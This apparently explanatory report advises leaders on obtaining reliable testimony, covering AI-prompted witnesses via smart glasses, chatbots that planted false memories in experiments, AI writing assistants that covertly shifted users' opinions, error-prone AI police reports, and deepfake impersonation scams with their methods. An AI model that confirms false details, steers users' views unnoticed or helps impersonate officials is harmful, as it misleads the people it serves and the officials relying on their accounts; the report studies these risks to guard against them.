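Leaders can also silence people by talking. In experiments for *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick made some team leaders feel powerful. Those leaders dominated the discussion, and their teams did worse. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded the leaders that every member could contribute. A minister would probably hear more if she asked her question and waited for an answer, instead of first explaining how well the programme was going.

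### Private meetings, closed hearings and town halls

Sending the aides out of the room removes people who might repeat what they hear, but a manager can still work out who complained. If the minister sees one nurse alone and asks the hospital about broken fridges the next day, the manager knows whom to blame. If the minister sees 30 nurses for ten minutes each, including some with nothing to report, the manager can only guess. The minister can protect the nurses further by asking about several subjects and waiting before acting.

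Aides are also useful witnesses, because they may know that a claim is wrong and can remember what the minister forgets. Someone from her private office could take notes, so that nobody from the hospital's own department would need to be in the room.

A closed hearing can help a witness who fears publicity, but it does little for one who fears their employer if the employer's lawyer or a senior colleague is sitting beside them. It also prevents outsiders from hearing and correcting a false answer. A committee could take the evidence in private, one witness at a time, and later publish the parts that do not identify anyone.

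At a town hall, everyone can see who speaks. A minister will learn which complaints people are willing to make in front of their managers, but she should not treat silence as agreement. She can learn more by collecting anonymous answers on paper. If people fear that someone will recognise their handwriting, she can ask a yes-or-no question and have each person toss a coin in private, answering "yes" on heads and truthfully on tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal what that person thinks, but she can still estimate how many people share the complaint.

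Suppose she asks 200 employees whether a manager has ever told them to change a figure. Each tosses a coin out of sight, writes "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that an employee has accused a manager. If 120 people write "yes", about 100 of them probably did so because their coin landed heads. The other 20 came from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees have probably been told to change a figure. With 200 people, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, and the method works only if employees trust it enough to follow the rules.

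### A witness with an AI in their glasses

Sending everyone else out of the room no longer guarantees that a witness is answering without help. SAN's *Google attempts to distance itself from smart glasses backlash with ‘intelligent eyewear’* (2026) reports that Google's planned "audio glasses" will let wearers hear answers from its Gemini chatbot through ear speakers, and that a later model will display information in front of their eyes. An AI system connected to such glasses could listen to a question, search a department's files and suggest a reply within seconds.

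Live AI help would weaken some questioning techniques more than others. Two inspectors who never visited a clinic could give matching descriptions of its layout if the same AI read them the floor plan. The AI would help less against evidence it didn't have, such as the minister's gate record, though it could advise the deputy to keep his answers vague. No published experiment appears to have tested either technique on people with live AI help.

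Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that in January 2026 Laimonas Jakstys, a claimant in a dispute over a company's ownership, paused for a long time before answering questions through an interpreter at the High Court in London. The opposing barrister and the interpreter heard interference coming from around him, and the judge told him to remove his smart glasses. A few questions later, a voice came out of the phone in his jacket. Jakstys suggested that ChatGPT had caused it. The judge found that someone on a call had been coaching him through the glasses, and rejected all his evidence.

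His pauses alone would have proved little, since testifying through an interpreter causes delays anyway. The sound exposed him, but text on a lens might not have. The court could then inspect the glasses, check the call log on his phone and hand both devices to his solicitor, none of which would have been easy if he had testified by video from another country.

American courts have dealt with AI help more directly. Berman (2026), in *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred*, describes an employment case in Michigan, *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*. Jones, who was representing herself, had ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyer questioned her under oath before trial. She said she was using it to learn how to proceed legally, as others would use a lawyer. The court told her not to get help with her answers from ChatGPT, any other AI platform or any other person. It later dismissed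 her case because she had repeatedly failed to comply with orders on other matters.

In a Florida case, *Templeton v. Osceola*, the plaintiff had good reasons to give evidence remotely, but the court found more persuasive the defendant's objection that nobody could monitor the plaintiff's use of AI. A camera pointed at a witness's face does not show what else is on the screen, and eye-correction software can make it hard to tell that the witness is reading. A leader who has to use video could send someone to sit in the room with the witness.

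Most of the new rules on smart glasses are meant to prevent secret recording, not to stop people from prompting witnesses. New York's ban on the glasses in state courthouses, which took effect on 20 July 2026, covers witnesses, but Andrus (2026), in *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings*, explains that officials wanted to prevent secret recording. TechRepublic's *England and Wales Courts Ban Meta Smart Glasses Over Recording Risks* reports that courts there gave a similar reason for prohibiting Meta's glasses and still allow phones. A phone and a small earpiece can be used to prompt a witness just as well as glasses can.

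The Welsh Parliament, the Senedd, had to decide what to do about prompting after Jason O'Connell, a Reform UK member, began reading speeches from his smart glasses. During a debate on 21 October 2026, the Labour leader Ken Skates interrupted him to ask whether his party still favoured road tolls, and joked about the script in his glasses. O'Connell replied that he could see straight through Skates. Price reports in *Reform MS ridiculed for relying on smart glasses in Senedd debates* that Skates then asked whether the glasses had supplied that line, and that O'Connell said he had not known the question was coming. This was probably true, but nobody watching could be sure.

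The Senedd's presiding officer at first allowed members to use smart glasses as teleprompters if they told him in advance, and let committee chairs decide for their own hearings. A week later he barred members from using them until the Senedd had completed a review (Price, 2026, *Smart glasses banned in Senedd until further notice*).

A complete ban would exclude some witnesses. On 1 December 2026, Donald Overton, a veteran who is blind in one eye and has limited sight in the other, testified to a US House committee. His AI glasses read his written statement to him through an earpiece and he repeated it aloud, according to *A blind Gulf War veteran calls on Congress to expand access* (Nieberg, 2026). The glasses helped him deliver a statement he had already submitted, whereas the court's instructions to Jones concerned help with answers.

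A leader could apply the same distinction by letting a witness use any device for an opening statement, then asking for all phones, glasses and earpieces before the questions begin. Someone who needs captions or translation could borrow a device that the leader's office has set up to do only that. It would be wrong to take away hearing aids, and many connect to phones, but the witness can leave the phone outside.

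## Witnesses whose accounts were shaped by their own use of AI

AI-shaped testimony is an account from a sincere witness whose own use of AI influenced its content or wording. The witness may have talked the events through with a chatbot, asked it what the events meant, or had it tidy up a written statement. A leader can't undo that influence by collecting every phone and earpiece before the questions begin. Techniques for exposing liars also do little good, because the witness believes the account.

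Suppose a nurse opened a box of vaccine in March and found that the ice packs had melted. In June she is due to tell the health minister about it, and she prepares with a chatbot. It could affect her account by three routes:

- **Memory.** The chatbot asks whether the temperature indicator on the box had turned red. By June she remembers a red indicator, although the box did not have one.
- **Belief.** She remembers the box correctly, but the chatbot persuades her that the delivery company turns off its refrigerators to save fuel. She tells the minister this as if she knew it.
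- **Wording.** Her memory and beliefs stay the same, but the chatbot turns "the ice packs had melted again" into "persistent cold-chain failures compromised the consignment".

The first problem is the most serious, because the nurse can no longer give the correct version even if she tries. The minister can deal with the second by asking what she saw herself, and with the third by asking her to describe it in her own words.

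### False memories from chatbots

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a leading question can change what people remember. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot makes this worse. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. The first group answered 25 questions in an online survey. A scripted chatbot asked the second group the same questions. A generative chatbot built on GPT-4 asked them of the third group and also commented on the answers. The fourth group went straight to the memory test.

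Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", when the robbers had arrived on foot. Chan and colleagues then asked everyone about the false details in a memory test, and counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards saying that a detail had been in the video.

| Before the memory test | False details accepted the same day | A week later |
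|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of the five false details, more than three times as many as people who had answered no questions. A week later, they accepted less than twice as many as the other group, because their errors had hardly changed while the other group's had nearly doubled through ordinary forgetting and guessing.

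Chan and colleagues also report that people questioned by the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people asked no questions, averaging 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3, and that their confidence remained higher a week later. But much of this gap may reflect how many people had false memories rather than how sure they were of them. Anyone with a false memory scored at least 1 for it, so the average of 0.475 must include people who had none and scored zero.

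The chatbot in this experiment was also much more misleading than an ordinary one, because the researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one.

Many of the same researchers ran two further experiments. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs again or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. Those who saw videos made from edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. A witness whose phone enhances the pictures they took at the scene could form false memories in the same way. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read an article, and some then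 read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them more.

The researchers planted the errors in all three experiments. No published study appears to have repeated them with people using an ordinary chatbot in their own way, so nobody knows how often an error like the nurse's red indicator would occur in practice. An ordinary chatbot isn't designed to invent details such as the tattoo, but it does tend to agree with its users. If the nurse wrongly recalled a red indicator herself, the chatbot might tell her that it was significant.

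There is better evidence that ordinary AI use makes people forget which ideas were their own. For *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants were less accurate about the source of material they had produced with AI. They did worst when the idea had come from one source and the text from the other. The experiment concerned ideas, not memories of events, but a witness who has mixed their own recollections with a chatbot's suggestions has a similar task in telling them apart.

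### Opinions picked up while writing

A witness can remember an event accurately but take their explanation of it from an AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts shifted towards that side, as judged by 500 other people, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

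In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether AI suggestions change people's attitudes simply by teaching them new arguments. The 2,582 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Suggestions that appeared while they were typing changed their attitudes more than similar points presented as fixed text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

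Warnings may work better when the AI is openly making a case, because people who know they are in an argument can resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot, and those who learned beforehand that it was meant to persuade them changed their minds less. By contrast, someone who accepts an AI's suggested ending to their sentence may feel that they thought of it themselves.

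These experiments dealt with opinions on public questions, and many participants may not have held theirs firmly. A nurse's belief that the ice packs had melted should be much harder to change than her belief about whose fault it was. But witnesses seldom separate what they saw from whom they blame, and leaders often ask them for both.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers were among the first professional witnesses to use AI to write their accounts. The most common product in the United States is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a narrative in the usual police report format. The officer then edits the draft and signs it.

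Because the software drafts the report from audio, it can't include anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, such as a man reaching for his waistband. It can also misreport what people said. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an Australian test on a past case. The draft said that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there were no threats.

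The reviewing officer caught that error. Draft One inserts deliberate mistakes for officers to find, so that they read their drafts. In a demonstration for WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, it wrote that an alibi "involving a time loop" had cleared a suspect. Deleting this shows that an officer has read the page. But an invented threat looks like any other sentence in a police report, and the officer has to remember the conversation or play it back to catch it. Officers in Warren, the city that gave the demonstration, need to write only 10% of each narrative themselves.

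Readers can't easily compensate when a report has been poorly checked. The American Civil Liberties Union of Oregon describes a study in which 92 reviewers could not tell which reports officers had written with AI, although they rated those reports as less accurate. A randomised trial in one police department also casts doubt on the software's main selling point, as it found that the software saved officers no time.

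An officer who reads a fluent AI draft before writing anything may later remember the draft rather than the event. The ACLU therefore wants officers to record their memories before an AI account can "contaminate" them, according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*. The ACLU's 2024 white paper also reports customers' complaints that Draft One performs worse in loud places and with long interviews.

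California regulated these reports in a law signed in October 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), each police agency must have a policy requiring such reports to name the AI program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. Only the final report counts as the officer's statement.

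Draft One, as the digital-rights group EFF described it, discarded the draft when the officer closed the window. Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer compare both versions and see what the officer changed. But the law does not require officers to note what they remembered before reading the draft, so nobody can tell from these records whether the draft changed an officer's memory.

Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Arizona, faced this problem in late 2026. A state trooper had arrested someone for drunk driving and filed a report written with another program, Truleo. A note on the report said that all the facts came solely from the officer's account. Fenzel released the suspect, saying that the original account was missing and that he could not tell what the AI had contributed, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The trooper may have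 described everything correctly, but the note gave Fenzel a reason to doubt the report and no way to check it.

The problem is worse if the AI has very little to work from. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* describes a case about immigration raids in Chicago in which a federal judge questioned agents' credibility, partly because at least one had used ChatGPT for a report on the use of force. She also found that official accounts differed from video. A court judges such a report largely by what the agent perceived, which a chatbot can only guess.

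### Statements in the witness's own words

Courts in England and Wales already expect a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), two brothers disagreed over what should happen to a body. According to Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI*, one brother and another witness said they had used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. Both said they had written the first drafts themselves, but neither gave those drafts to the court. The judge could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words and gave them less weight. The law firm Reed Smith observes that a court may be unable to tell afterwards whether AI's help was cosmetic or influenced the account.

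The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, was already considering new rules by then. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Using AI for transcription and spelling checks would remain acceptable. New South Wales already requires witness statements to include a declaration that AI did not generate their content.

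Some of those consulted thought existing safeguards such as cross-examination might be enough, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). The CJC's final report, which Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates to 29 October, went further than the proposal. It recommended that witnesses declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives an example of the influence this might address. An employee supplies true notes about a failed software project, and an AI assistant chooses which events to emphasise and makes the causes sound more certain. Checking the statement for errors would not remove that influence.

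The recommendation is not yet in force, and "influenced" will be hard to define. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) warns that the word could cover sensible uses such as ordering evidence chronologically. The declaration may also miss the most serious cases, because it concerns AI used in preparing the statement. A witness who discussed the events with a chatbot in April and wrote the statement unaided in June could arguably sign it. And if people forget which ideas came from AI, as Zindulka and colleagues found, some witnesses will sign a false declaration in good faith.

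A more extreme case arose in a rape trial in Lewes, during which the court learned that the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The complainant's phone contained a summary of their account and 24 likely questions with suggested answers. The AI had introduced the summary as a way to see "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The judge decided that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and stopped the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible.

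The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in June (*R v FGD*, 2026). The complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, and had sent texts to friends at the time of the events. A jury could compare the interview and texts with the complainant's later answers. The court also noted that human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no full record, whereas here the jury could read everything the AI had suggested. It still wanted courts and lawyers to firmly discourage all witnesses from preparing with AI.

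The record was incomplete because the court did not know what the complainant had typed into the AI. The prompts "Help me remember that night" and "make my story hold up" could produce similar pages, but a jury would learn very different things about the witness from each prompt.

### Letters that look alike and letters that don't

Most of the AI-shaped testimony that reaches politicians comes in letters, emails and complaints, and nobody cross-examines the senders. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator by late 2024. According to Mondaq, the BBC has reported that complaints to British schools and councils that once filled a single sheet now run to 20 pages.

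Recipients can't easily tell who wrote a letter. In a field experiment in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. The legislators' reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI emails, even though GPT-3 was far weaker than current models. Kreps and Kriner made up the senders, but a legislator would find it just as hard to tell how much AI had contributed to a real constituent's letter.

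Politicians' staff have traditionally judged how independent letters are by comparing their wording. If 500 people send the same paragraph, an organisation probably supplied it, and staff may count the letters as one campaign. AI makes this method unreliable. A campaign can use AI to word its 500 letters differently, so that they seem to come from people who each decided to write on their own. Or ten nurses in ten towns may each notice that their vaccine is too warm, ask the same chatbot to help them report it, and send letters so similar that an official suspects a campaign and ignores them.

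To tell these cases apart, the official should compare the facts in the letters. Ten nurses who each opened a box can each give a date, batch number and delivery time. Campaign supporters who know only what the organisers told them will have few details of their own, and AI may have invented the ones they give.

### Why ten witnesses may count as two

Leaders usually trust an account more when many people give it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the witnesses make the same mistakes. Suppose ten villagers estimate how many days their clinic was closed last winter, and each is typically wrong by about ten days. If their errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, and the average of the ten is typically wrong by only about three days. If all ten asked the same chatbot for help, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel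 their errors.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 when all the errors are identical. If *n* witnesses are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at *r*, the variance of their average (the typical squared error) is

σ² (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*) / *n*

where σ² is the variance for one witness. The average of *m* independent witnesses would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses who would be worth as much as the *n* correlated ones:

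*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

With ten villagers and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Their average would typically be wrong by about seven days instead of three.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 witnesses | Value of 100 witnesses | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
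| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten more villagers who used the same chatbot would raise the group's value from 1.8 independent witnesses to only 1.9. One villager who had marked the closures on a calendar would add a full independent witness, and probably a more accurate one. The formula strictly applies only to estimates that can be averaged, but it is a reasonable rough guide for other accounts.

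Witnesses influenced one another long before AI. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people videos of the same event from different angles and let them discuss it. Afterwards, 71% reported something that they could have learned only from their partner. In 2005, the Court of Appeal justified its ban on coaching witnesses by warning that those trained together may bring their accounts into line without meaning to. Witnesses who have talked to each other usually know that they have, and they can influence only the people they meet. But millions of strangers use the same few AI models, so one model could shape the accounts of many witnesses who have never met and don't know that they share a source.

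Nobody appears to have measured *r* for witnesses who use AI, so the evidence that shared models make people's accounts converge comes from other kinds of writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that short stories became about 10% more similar to each other when the writers could get ideas from GPT-4. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. AI suggestions, which tended towards pizza and Christmas, made the Indians' writing more like the Americans' in content as well as style, since a person who accepted "pizza" changed what they reported.

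Witnesses who use different chatbots may not be independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

None of these studies involved people describing something they had seen, and *r* is probably low for facts a witness noticed clearly and wrote down. It should be higher for causes, blame and half-remembered details, where the witness has more reason to accept a suggestion. A leader can look for errors that the accounts share. Three witnesses who all correctly mention a green lorry may simply have seen it, but if all three mention a tattoo that the man did not have, they probably got it from the same place.

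### People who would otherwise say nothing

A leader who rejected every account that involved AI would lose some witnesses. The nurse may write poorly, or in a language that nobody in the ministry reads. In Liang and colleagues' study, AI use in consumer complaints was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. The Civil Justice Council did not want to discourage people without lawyers from using AI translation, since they may be unable to pay a translator. Guidance for English judges accepts that a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some of these people.

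The final recommendations are stricter about translation. A professional human translator would still have to certify every translation for the court, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) explains. That makes sense when the outcome of a trial may depend on one word. For a minister with 4,000 letters, it would be enough to keep the originals and have a person translate the few that matter most.

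AI help can also make testimony more informative. A frightened junior employee may send two angry lines, and a chatbot that asks when the incident happened and who else was there could turn them into something an inspector can check. This is safe as long as the questions are open, such as "What did the box look like?" A question like "Had the indicator turned red?" may change what the nurse remembers. Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher (2009) tested a paper booklet of instructions and open questions that witnesses filled in soon after seeing an event. People who used it reported more correct details than people who wrote down what they remembered without it. A chatbot could do the same job if its developers stopped it from commenting on the answers.

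So the minister loses little if the nurse dictates her account and AI only corrects the spelling, but more if AI decides what to include.

### What to ask a witness

The most useful first question is "What did you see before you consulted anything?" It lets the minister separate the melted ice packs the nurse saw from the theory about the delivery company, without accusing the nurse of anything. The minister should ask it before anyone reads out the written statement, because hearing it will remind the nurse of the polished version.

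The minister should next ask whether any notes, messages or photographs exist from that time. The nurse may have texted her sister in March that the ice packs had melted again and that she had sent two boxes back. That text is still testimony, but no later conversation with a chatbot can have changed it. If the red indicator appears only in the June statement, the minister should ask about it separately. The detail could still be true, since people often remember real details later and leave things out of text messages.

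The minister can then ask which AI tools the nurse used and what for. The nurse may answer wrongly even if she is trying to help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label before their chat later reported having seen one. The saved conversation is better evidence than her memory, and it should include what she typed as well as the replies.

Asking for that conversation may deter a nurse from coming forward if she expects the minister's staff to search her phone. In the Lewes case, the trial judge ordered a download of the complainant's entire phone, and the Court of Appeal was concerned about how intrusive this was. The minister could ask the nurse to show only the part of the conversation about the vaccine, and tell her that using AI won't count against her.

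A witness's own account is easier to get at the start. A health department could ask staff who notice a fault to record a 30-second voice message before they open any writing tool, and store it unedited with the finished report. Police officers could likewise record what they remember before watching the footage, then add any corrections under a separate heading. AI could still write the full report, and anyone who doubted it could play the original recording.

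## Impersonation of trusted contacts

A leader who doubts what officials and witnesses have told her may call someone outside the reporting line, such as a retired general, a foreign minister she has known for years or a friend who runs a shipping company. Downs recommended bypasses of this kind, and Trump learned from one telephone call that the aircraft carrier was not on fire. Such calls are an informal check on official channels, but they are independent only if the person on the line is really the one the leader meant to reach. An impostor who can pass for a trusted contact decides what she hears, and she will probably question it less than she would a briefing.

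### A familiar voice as a credential

A credential is something people accept as proof of identity, such as a passport or a password. People who know each other have always used voices and faces this way, usually without noticing. This worked well because a person's voice is always available, nobody else can borrow it, and only a gifted mimic could copy it.

Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and listeners usually mistake the copy for the real person. A prime minister broadcasts her face and voice every week, and she can't replace them as she could a stolen password. Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026) describes an Indian government warning that fraudsters may also collect faces in private, by recording people during fake job interviews, and use the recordings to get past facial checks on bank accounts.

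TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes a 2026 study by Fred Heiding and colleagues, in which up to 36.1% of 4,100 American adults said they would obey an AI caller posing as a relative in distress, or were unsure whether they would. Persuasiveness mattered more than how human the voice sounded. The participants were predicting their own behaviour, not facing a real scam. Still, the result suggests that the most dangerous impostor is one who knows what the real contact would be calling about that week.

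### A meeting with the prime minister of Singapore

In May 2026, a business figure discovered that he had sent at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) to people posing as members of Singapore's government. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes how they did it. They first messaged him on WhatsApp, using a profile photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and told him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The scammers seemed to be choosing business people who had dealt with officials before and would find such a message less surprising.

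They then emailed a request for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. As proof, they included what looked like a government letter of guarantee, with the prime minister's signature and a promise of repayment within 15 business days. The email came from proton.me, a service open to anyone. The victim also signed a non-disclosure agreement, which gave him a reason not to ask anyone else about the request.

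The most elaborate false proof was a Zoom meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists the supposed participants, including Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates and the investment company BlackRock. After the meeting, someone posing as a lawyer persuaded the victim to send the money, which he did in several transfers to a company's bank account. He later suspected something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May.

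When the police obtained footage of the meeting, they saw that the speakers' lips did not match their words and that all the speech came through one account. They concluded that the scammers had laid false sound over pre-recorded video. Pre-recorded video can't respond to questions, but the meeting did not require the prime minister to answer any. Officials gave briefings, and the prime minister closed by acknowledging the victim's attendance, for which the scammers needed little more than the victim's name. Few guests would interrupt a prime minister to check that the video was live, for example by asking him to touch his ear. The other participants made the meeting more convincing, but they added no independent evidence because they all came from the same scammers.

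The Singapore Police Force had warned about such meetings on 6 May. Some earlier victims had realised they were being scammed only when the scammers asked for more money, and others when they checked with the person impersonated. The victim who lost S$4.9 million could evidently reach the real Secretary, so a call before the first transfer would probably have prevented the entire loss.

### Messages from a false Marco Rubio

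In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign* explains that this was not the US Secretary of State's real email address. The impostor used AI-generated voice and text messages to contact at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text invitation to talk on Signal.

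The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts, but no request seems to have succeeded. By 3 July the department had discovered the attempt and warned every embassy and consulate. An official told Lee (2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*) that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

An impostor can record a voicemail several times, send the best version, and never have to answer a question. A message on Signal was plausible because senior officials had used the app. Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert* reports that Trump's national security adviser had created a Signal group to discuss air strikes in Yemen, and that it included the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

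Someone had impersonated Wiles herself that spring. Senators, governors and business leaders received calls and texts from a person who seemed to have the contact list from her personal phone, though the messages came from other numbers, SecurityWeek reports. An impostor can use a stolen contact list to learn who knows whom, which is hard to work out from public sources. This impostor knew less about Wiles's work and asked questions she would already have known the answers to, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*.

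### A senator's call with a false minister

In September 2024, a more ambitious impostor emailed Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently been Ukraine's foreign minister and whom Cardin had met. They arranged a video call. SecurityWeek's *Sophistication of AI-Backed Operation Targeting Senator Points to Future of Deepfake Schemes* quotes a Senate security notice that described the caller as "consistent in appearance and sound to past encounters".

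The caller asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory and added, "I need to know your answer." He then asked politically charged questions about the coming American election. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

This was a conversation, and Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* describes what seemed to be a live connection. Impostors could therefore hold an interactive video call 20 months before the Singapore scam came to light, and the Singapore group may have just found recordings easier. But an impostor in a conversation has to choose what to say, and the false Kuleba gave himself away by asking questions the real one would not have asked. Cardin later said he had realised immediately, but the Senate notice suggests that he and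 his staff became suspicious only once those questions began.

Kuleba was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The newspaper also reports that David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, had taken a video call earlier that year from someone posing as a former president of Ukraine. Pranksters and spies want answers, and a leader can't take an answer back, whereas a bank can sometimes stop a payment. If Cardin had revealed something confidential, the State Department's check would have come too late.

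### False lawyers and false private secretaries

In two cases made public in late 2026, the accused had allegedly prepared for victims to seek confirmation. On 5 November, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men over the theft of about $129 million from companies. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes the alleged method. The group found employees who could approve large payments and sent them a confidential document to sign, supposedly from their chief executive. It then arranged a call in the chief executive's cloned voice, sometimes with video.

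The false chief executive referred the employee to a lawyer at an international firm. The group usually used a real lawyer's name, so an employee who looked it up would have found a real person with suitable credentials. One of the accused kept a handwritten script with lines meant to stop employees discussing the calls with colleagues, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). No court has convicted the three men, and lawyers for one of them deny that he was involved.

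In October 2024, impostors convinced an employee of a large New York investment bank to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office, which the impostors had not spoken to, stopped the payment before the money left.

In October 2026, Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, members of his family and a bodyguard. Arab News' *Mexico busts network that used AI to clone VIP voices* reports that they were accused of impersonating Supreme Court justices, governors and presidential staff. Someone posing as a private secretary would ask an official or business person for a personal number, saying that "my boss" wanted to call. Someone posing as the boss then called, citing orders from above. According to Excélsior's *De exsecretario de finanzas de Fausto Vallejo a líder de red*, the group also faked exchanges of texts and voice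 notes between officials and sent them to victims as further proof.

Besides money, the callers asked for government jobs and contracts. An official who loses money will probably discover the fraud eventually, but one who hires somebody as a favour to a fake judge may never mention it to the real judge, and so may never find out. The five accused face proceedings for extortion. The authorities have not disclosed the number of victims or the total sum, according to El Imparcial's *Cae Luis Miranda Contreras, exfuncionario de Michoacán, junto con su esposa* (2026).

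Nobody has published a count of such attempts against political leaders. For companies, Help Net Security cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of heads of information security reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the past year, and 36% on a video call. The survey figures do not show how many of these attempts succeeded. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) mentions a private bank that transferred $108 million after scammers used a clone of a law firm's managing partner.

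### Calling back on a number already held

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) advises people to independently find a number for the supposed caller and call it. If a known contact writes from a new number or app, the FBI recommends confirming the change through a platform the two have already used. This usually takes a few minutes and would have exposed the impostor in all three main cases above.

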